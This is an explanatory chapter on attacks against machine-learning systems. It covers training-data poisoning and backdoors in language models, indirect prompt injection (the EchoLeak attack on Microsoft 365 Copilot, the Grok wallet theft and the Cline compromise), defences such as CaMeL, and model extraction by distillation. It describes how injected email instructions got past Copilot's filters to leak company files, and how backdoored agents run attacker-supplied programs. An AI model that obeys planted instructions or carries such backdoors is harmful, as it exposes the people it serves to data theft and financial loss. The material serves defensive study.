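Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by what the attacker wants. *Availability* poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so that its owner cannot use it. *Targeted* poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance. *Backdoor* poisoning changes its behaviour on any input that contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets (2017), researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch.

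The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list all involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify it.

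Availability poisoning is the easiest kind to notice, because the model's accuracy drops. It also takes a lot of data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the text was corrupt. They compared the models' *perplexity* on clean text, which measures how unpredictable a model finds each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

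Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues proved that if the training objective varied smoothly with ε, a would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data are responsible. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the poisoned share. Other things being equal, an attacker who wants to spoil a model trained on ten times as much text needs ten times as much poison.

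### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors follow a different rule. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the amount that makes the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text, and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

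The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test this, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

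The team then tried a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The team summarised the results with a fitted curve,

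success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, the curve gives a success rate of 80 per cent in a dataset of 1,000 and 76 per cent in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit as well, but a hundredfold increase in data clearly made little difference.

One likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so extra clean text does little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

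### What a fixed number does to the attacker's costs

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table compares this total with 0.1 per cent of training data, the share that Yiming Zhang and colleagues had earlier assumed an attacker could control.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
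|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

When poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the training data grows, while the developer has more text to check and the attacker has more places to hide the documents. If it took a fixed share of the training data instead, attackers would have to write more of them each time the data grew, and the largest models would be the best protected.

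Anthropic argues in its account of the experiment that an attacker's main problem is getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard this is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They simulated the posting, to avoid harming real sites, and followed the text through an openly published data pipeline. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. Of the comments placed there, 71.9 per cent survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

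0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, which would be a lot of work by hand but is feasible with automated software. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser, and sites may block automated posting in ways that the simulation didn't include. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

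### From gibberish to harmful commands

The main backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested makes a model write gibberish, which is a nuisance, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models. They also measured this backdoor straight after pretraining, whereas developers train a model much further before release. They left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

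In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a far more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on only clean data to become agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

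Two types of trigger produced very different results. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker must place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the file path set off the backdoor in the largest model on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, and the rare string did so on 10.5 per cent. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. For the smallest model, the figures were 13.1 and 2.1 per cent. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

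At 0.1 per cent, the poison in this attack amounted to about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish, so the fixed number of documents in the 2025 experiment can't be enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues didn't test the more effective file-path trigger with so little poison, so it is still unknown how few documents the dangerous version needs.

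### Defences and what they miss

Developers can start by controlling where their data comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions. But reputable sources can also be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. Developers working in languages with little text online can't be as selective, and an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text they collect.

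Filters target documents that differ from the rest, or that make a model worse when added to its training data. Random gibberish is fairly easy to catch. Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary-looking technical prose that stated the false rule, which gives a filter little to detect. With the file-path trigger, this prose scored 92.7 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for imitations of a conversation with an agent. A simple backdoor also needs so few documents that an attack can succeed even if a filter removes most of them. If a filter removes 95 per cent of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final data has to get 5,000 as far as the filter, which is still not many.

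Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, but left in about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions.

If a model has been trained on poisoned documents, a defender can still search it for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits three weaknesses of backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can repeat parts of them, sometimes including the trigger. A trigger also draws an unusual amount of the model's attention and makes its output much less random. An incomplete trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false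 alarms. The scanner needs the model's parameters, so customers who can only query a model can't use it. It also works best when the backdoor produces one fixed response, and might miss one that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways.

Another search method sometimes finds prompts related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose safety training stopped working when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The search found prompts about role-playing an archaic character. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would at least know where to look next. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 models with backdoors for comparing such methods. The defender in this benchmark has a model's parameters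 but not its training data, and doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the model.

Retraining has weakened some backdoors but not others. Souly and colleagues retrained models that had a backdoor making them switch to German, using examples of German questions with English answers. This cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in one model and to below 30 per cent in another. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to plant it during fine-tuning, but further training on clean examples of better and worse answers deactivated it. The backdoor of Hu and colleagues, however, survived three stages of clean training. With the file-path trigger, its success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last.

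These results make sense if later training removes a planted behaviour mainly when it happens to teach the opposite. Training a model to answer in English counteracts a planted switch to German, and safety training counteracts a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. But training a model to use a computer doesn't contradict a false rule about one company's file paths. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't deliberately choose training that counteracts it.

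Graf and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well. They planted a preference for one brand over a rival, with no trigger. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, general training on chat and safety data cut the shift towards the favoured brand from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points. This training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models. Training may remove a preference that shows in ordinary conversation more easily than one that appears only with a trigger, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

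Since none of these defences is complete, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do. If the agent works in an isolated environment and needs a person's approval for risky commands, a planted command may do little harm even if nobody finds the trigger. These limits don't help when the text the model writes is harmful, such as biased advice.

### Poisoning as protection for artists

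Some people poison training data to protect their own work. Anyone who fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's pictures can produce new pictures in that artist's style. *Glaze*, a free program released in March 2023, makes small changes to an artist's pictures before they go online. As in an evasion attack on a deepfake detector, the changes are hard for people to see, but a model processes the picture as if it were in a different style. A generator trained on such pictures should learn the wrong style.

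Nightshade, from the same team, is designed to damage the generator. It alters pictures so that they still seem to match their captions, but a model processes them as pictures of something else. A generator trained on enough of them learns to associate a word with the wrong thing. *Nightshade* (2023) gives the example of Disney applying the tool to its pictures of Cinderella. The purpose is to make it risky for companies to train on the work of artists who have opted out. Related tools, such as Anti-DreamBooth, are meant to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on photographs of a particular person, and others are meant to spoil deepfake edits of a photograph.

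*Glaze* (2023) already acknowledged that anyone can still copy an artist's style from older, unprotected pictures, and that the protection may not stand up to future methods. In the Glaze team's own tests, the protection withstood simple smoothing of the pixels.

Stronger methods soon followed. The survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) reports that image reconstruction could easily remove early protections against deepfakes, and that a protection designed for one way of editing images often fails against another. In late 2023, the Glaze team received the code for IMPRESS, a removal method, from its developers before publication and wrote a response. After further attacks, the team released Glaze 2.1 and, according to *GLEAN* (2024), said it was more resistant. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze at its highest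 setting, along with Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and concluded that such protections are unreliable.

LightShed, a system from 2025, is designed to remove the protective changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which used LightShed to study Glaze and Nightshade, describes how the system scores how likely each picture is to carry protection, estimates the added pattern, and subtracts it to produce a cleaned copy.

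This weakens one of the main arguments for Nightshade. Its developers had reasoned that even if a company learned to detect the poisoned pictures, it would have to leave them out of its training data, which is what the artists wanted. A company that can remove the poison well enough could train on the pictures anyway. Nightshade could still force companies to check and clean millions of pictures, but it would no longer keep them out of the training data.

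Artists have to protect a picture before they put it online. A company or a mimic can then save the picture, wait for a better removal method and try as often as they like. An update such as Glaze 2.1 doesn't protect copies already saved. The protection programs are also free to download, so anyone designing a removal method can study them.

People who poison language models, like artists who protect their pictures with Glaze, have to act before their opponents do. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because developers can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has finished. But developers have to find a few hundred documents among billions without knowing what they look like, whereas someone who wants to copy an artist's style already has the pictures and can guess which program protected them. Glaze may still stop a mimic who doesn't clean the pictures,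 but artists can't count on it to protect a picture for as long as copies exist.

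## Prompt injection against an office assistant

Prompt injection works on a model that people already use. The attacker only has to get instructions into something the model reads, whereas an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for somebody to train a model on it.

Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user and types the instructions in. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document that somebody else's assistant then reads. The text may be invisible to people, for instance if it is white on a white background. Microsoft says indirect injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to it.

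In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed an indirect injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. A single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak confidential data, even if the recipient never opened it.

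### How a stranger's email reached company files

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an employee asks a question, the software searches for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the finders' own account, Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage and Office files, the company's internal SharePoint sites, and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but outsiders can add material to what it searches by emailing an employee.

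Suppose an employee asks Copilot about parental leave. The search returns the leave policy, a confidential staffing plan and the attacker's email, which the attacker has written to match questions on many topics. All three go into the prompt. The model follows the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in the prompt and putting it into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

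Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the team got past all of them. A classifier was supposed to block emails containing instructions for an AI, but this email read like ordinary instructions to an employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those sites could fetch content from elsewhere. Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, but the email could suppress that too.

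Several of these are ordinary software bugs. Microsoft could fix the link filter and the list of approved sites without changing the model. The model would still follow the email's instructions, but it would have no way to send the data out.

The attack could reach anything in the model's prompt, including the conversation so far, the retrieved documents, and the names of the user and the company, but not everything the employee could open. But the email stayed in the mailbox, so the assistant could retrieve it again when answering later questions.

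Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application, meaning it needed no particular action from the victim. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), less surprised, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which a model hides private data in a link. Many of those attacks required the victim to click the link, and removing that step made the attack much more practical.

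### The fix, the repeats and a real loss

Aim's team told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. A victim would have had trouble noticing an attack, though, because it needed no click and Copilot's answer didn't have to mention the email.

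Microsoft's account of its defences, published in July 2025, doesn't discuss EchoLeak, but it explains how the company dealt with a similar image-based leak reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger. Microsoft blocked that way of sending data out, then looked for variants and blocked some of those too. A product as large as Microsoft 365 has many ways to send data out, and the defenders have to find them all.

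Other researchers and attackers can keep looking for flaws. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, describes another command-injection flaw in Copilot that could also disclose information to an outsider. In December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. A documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated space for running code, failed. Microsoft had patched all three flaws by 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too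 little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

Criminals have also begun trying indirect injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a lure for the human reader.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to steal cryptocurrency from the wallet of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok could use the wallet through Bankrbot, an AI agent that makes transactions. The attacker sent Grok a coded message on the social network X, and the two systems transferred 3 billion tokens out of the wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports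 that about 80 per cent of the funds were returned and the rest remained in dispute.

Bankr's founder said that Grok's X account had complete control of the wallet, so anyone who could influence what Grok posted could move the money. The attacker had also given the wallet a digital collectible that helped unlock the agent's transfer tools, so an outsider could expand the agent's permissions before exploiting them.

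### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Databases have long been open to a similar attack, called SQL injection. Many websites store their records in a database and query it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a page asks for a customer's name, and the program pastes the reply into a command to find that customer's orders. An attacker who types SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to copy or alter the entire database.

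Programmers can prevent it with a *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a value to look up, even if it is valid SQL.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models offer no equivalent. A model repeatedly calculates

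p(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. In EchoLeak, those tokens included Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question, the company's files and the stranger's email, one after another. Nothing in the calculation reserves a place for instructions. A developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens as well, and the model has only learned from examples how much attention to pay to them.

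Training can therefore make a model much less likely to follow the email, but it can't rule that out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. His argument depends on how current models work, so it wouldn't apply to a design that enforced the boundary between instructions and data.

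Security engineers have long called a program with wide powers a *confused deputy* when someone with fewer powers tricks it into using its own. The stranger who sent the EchoLeak email couldn't open the company's files, but Copilot could, and it acted on the stranger's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

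SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and he warns that they may go through a similar decade of breaches.

### Training and prompting the model to resist

Microsoft distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Most attempts to make the model itself resist attacks are probabilistic.

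One example is Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that makes outside text look different from the user's request. The software may put random markers around an email, insert a special symbol between its words, or convert it into a code that the model can still read. The developer then instructs the model not to obey anything in text marked this way. Microsoft also has a classifier, Prompt Shields, trained on known injections in several languages. Since July 2026, the company's email security product has automatically quarantined messages in which it detects an injection with high confidence, according to a notice from Microsoft (2026).

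A prompt-injection classifier has the same trade-off as a deepfake detector. The EchoLeak email resembled a normal message to an employee, so a threshold strict enough to stop it might also have stopped real messages from customers and suppliers. Attackers can also try many wordings. In a public contest Microsoft held to test such defences, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts.

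*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using adaptive attackers with plenty of computing power. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but in the retest most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against Spotlighting, one of the defences, as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

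Defences for agents that look at web pages have done no better. These agents click and type on a user's behalf, and a hostile pop-up can carry the injection in the image the agent sees. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 web pages with pop-ups that looked like routine requests, such as to sign in again or allow notifications. The pop-up's button led to the attacker's site or downloaded a file, but its destination was visible only in the page's code. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

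The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, but not its parameters, and had at most ten tries per page. Zhang and colleagues tested one agent that saw only screenshots and another that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against four of the defences.

| Defence | Screenshots only: fixed / adaptive attack | Screenshots and page elements: fixed / adaptive attack |
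|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% / not tested | 89.3% / not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5 / 96.1% | 87.0 / 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses the screenshot | 24.3 / 78.3% | 15.9 / 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 60.9 / 88.3% | 70.4 / 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of caution | 36.9 / 69.8% | 90.9 / 95.2% |

Averaged across all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 per cent of the time against both agents. But about 90 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence at all, and most of the defences hardly stopped even the fixed pop-ups, so the average shows little about the value of adapting. SnapGuard's results are better evidence, because it had stopped most of the fixed attacks. It did so largely by checking how complex the image was, and the attackers got around that check by changing the pop-up's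 wording and the page's appearance.

The agents ran on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and a leading model might resist better. But when Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked and tried them on agents built on two other models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, the average success rates were still between 84 and 95 per cent.

They also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and it then stopped all the fixed attacks. But it had seen those pages in training, and they didn't test it against an attacker who adapted again. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77 per cent for the other, and at the higher rate users would probably turn it off.

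### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Like NIST, Microsoft advises developers to plan for attacks that succeed. The main principle is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task.

The risk from prompt injection depends most on which permissions an AI assistant combines. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three in EchoLeak. An assistant that lacks any one of them can't leak private data to an outsider in this way, even if an injection succeeds.

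David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Copilot couldn't have opened a confidential staffing plan while a stranger's email was in its prompt, and EchoLeak would have failed. But Copilot also couldn't compare a supplier's emailed quote with the department's budget, which is the sort of work people buy office assistants to do.

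As a smaller step, companies can label sensitive files and use Microsoft's settings to stop Copilot from summarising them. Keeping the most sensitive files away from the model should reduce what a successful attack can steal. Ravia believed that no setting available to customers could have prevented EchoLeak, and that may well be right.

An agent's permissions can also be wider than they look. In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, added a bot that read problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the bot could run commands. It could read Cline's source code but not change it. However, Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the bot shared temporary storage with the system that published new releases, and an attacker who took over the bot could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

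The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. It removed the bot within half an hour, but deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one working. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without the user's consent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that the version stayed up for about eight hours and that developers downloaded it about 4,000 times. It also says the attacker had obtained the credential by injecting a prompt into the title of a GitHub issue. Cline says nobody took any user data. The company now plans to give any future automation of this kind read-only access and no ability to run commands.

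In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that separates trusted from untrusted data to preserve more of an assistant's usefulness. In CaMeL, an ordinary program supervises two models. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the caterer's latest invoice to the accounts department.

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the caterer's latest email, extract the invoice, look up the address of the accounts department, and send the invoice there.
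2. A reading model extracts the invoice from the email. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can make it return the wrong thing but can't make it send anything.
3. The supervising program runs the plan and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks this record against rules set in advance. If the recipient's address had come from the caterer's email instead of the company directory, for example, a rule could block the message or ask the employee first.

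The planning model never receives the email, so the email can't add steps to the plan. This gives some of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because the plan is fixed before the untrusted data arrives. The supervising program and its rules enforce this guarantee, so it doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended assistant. Some tasks are hard for CaMeL because the plan depends on what an email says, for example when an employee asks the assistant to do whatever the manager's latest message requests.

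CaMeL also protects only what its rules cover. A malicious email can still make the reading model write a false summary, since writing one requires no forbidden action. EchoLeak would also have been difficult to stop, because Copilot only had to write an answer and the browser sent the data. CaMeL would probably have stopped it only if the designers had thought to treat displaying an image as sending data to its host.

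Human approval is a simpler check. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to read it and press send. Microsoft considers this very effective against leaks and unwanted actions, although it makes the software less convenient. It works best for actions that are rare and easy to judge, since somebody who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them. It also can't prevent actions that the software takes without asking, as in EchoLeak, where the browser loaded the image automatically.

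## Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction takes only ordinary queries, so a model may work as its owner intended even while someone is copying it. That person can then use the copy without paying and remove any restrictions the owner had imposed.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how much each answer reveals about it. An attacker can use school algebra to copy a small model that reports exact scores. That method doesn't work on a large language model, but a developer can train another model on the large model's answers. In 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale with answers from its model Claude.

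### Solving for a small model

Companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers train a model online and query it for a fee. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to copy such models. The simplest case is *logistic regression*, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant to get a total z, and turns z into a probability:

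p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Anyone who sees p can reverse the last step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each exact score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The model computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of pounds and x₂ is the number of missed payments. The attacker doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b, and submits details for three made-up applicants.

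| Income (x₁) | Missed payments (x₂) | Score (p) | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₁ + b = −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0759 | −2.5 | w₂ + b = −2.5 |

The solution is b = −1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −1.5. The attacker can now score any applicant without asking the lender, and can work out that somebody with one missed payment needs an income of £50,000 to reach a score of 50 per cent.

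A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided each one adds new information. If the third applicant had earned £20,000 and missed no payments, the query would have been wasted, because the first two scores already determine the third.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of two-category logistic models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost less than $0.10. The cost doesn't depend on how much data the owner used to train the model. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters took more queries to copy. After 11,125 queries, the copy matched the original on 99.96 per cent of test items.

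An obvious defence is to return only the label, such as "approve" or "reject". The team could still copy two-category models to over 99 per cent agreement, but needed 827 queries on average, about 20 times as many as when the models also returned scores. Rounding the scores to four or five decimal places made no difference for the models with several categories, and rounding to two or three still left the attacker much better off than with labels alone. An attacker who wants to evade a spam filter or a watermark detector may find a copy to practise on well worth a few thousand queries.

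### Training on a model's answers

A large language model has billions of parameters, but its customers mostly see only the text it produces. Some services also used to return the probability of each token, but many have restricted this because of the risk of model extraction, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Attackers therefore usually copy what the model can do rather than its parameters.

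The method is called *distillation*. A developer collects prompts, gets a strong "teacher" model to answer them, and trains a "student" model to predict those answers. If an answer consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, training adjusts the student to lower

−Σ ln q(aᵢ | prompt, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. This is the same kind of next-token training as pretraining, but on text chosen to teach a particular skill. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

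Distillation works especially well when the teacher writes out its reasoning, because the student gets an example of every step. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers and training favours the correct ones, so often the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on mathematics problems. Distillation alone usually produced less accurate models than reinforcement learning alone. But distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning afterwards made the student more likely to solve them on the first attempt.

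In tests by Anthropic, reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent.

The original model's safeguards may not carry over to the copy. Some are separate classifiers that run on the developer's servers, so a copier never receives them. The student could in principle learn to refuse dangerous requests by training on the teacher's refusals, but somebody collecting answers about programming will see few refusals and can delete them. Anthropic reports that distillation can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. A copier can add new safeguards, but the original developer can't ensure that this happens.

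### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the model. Claude isn't sold in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

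Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed further campaigns to seven companies, including the first three.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
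| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no total |

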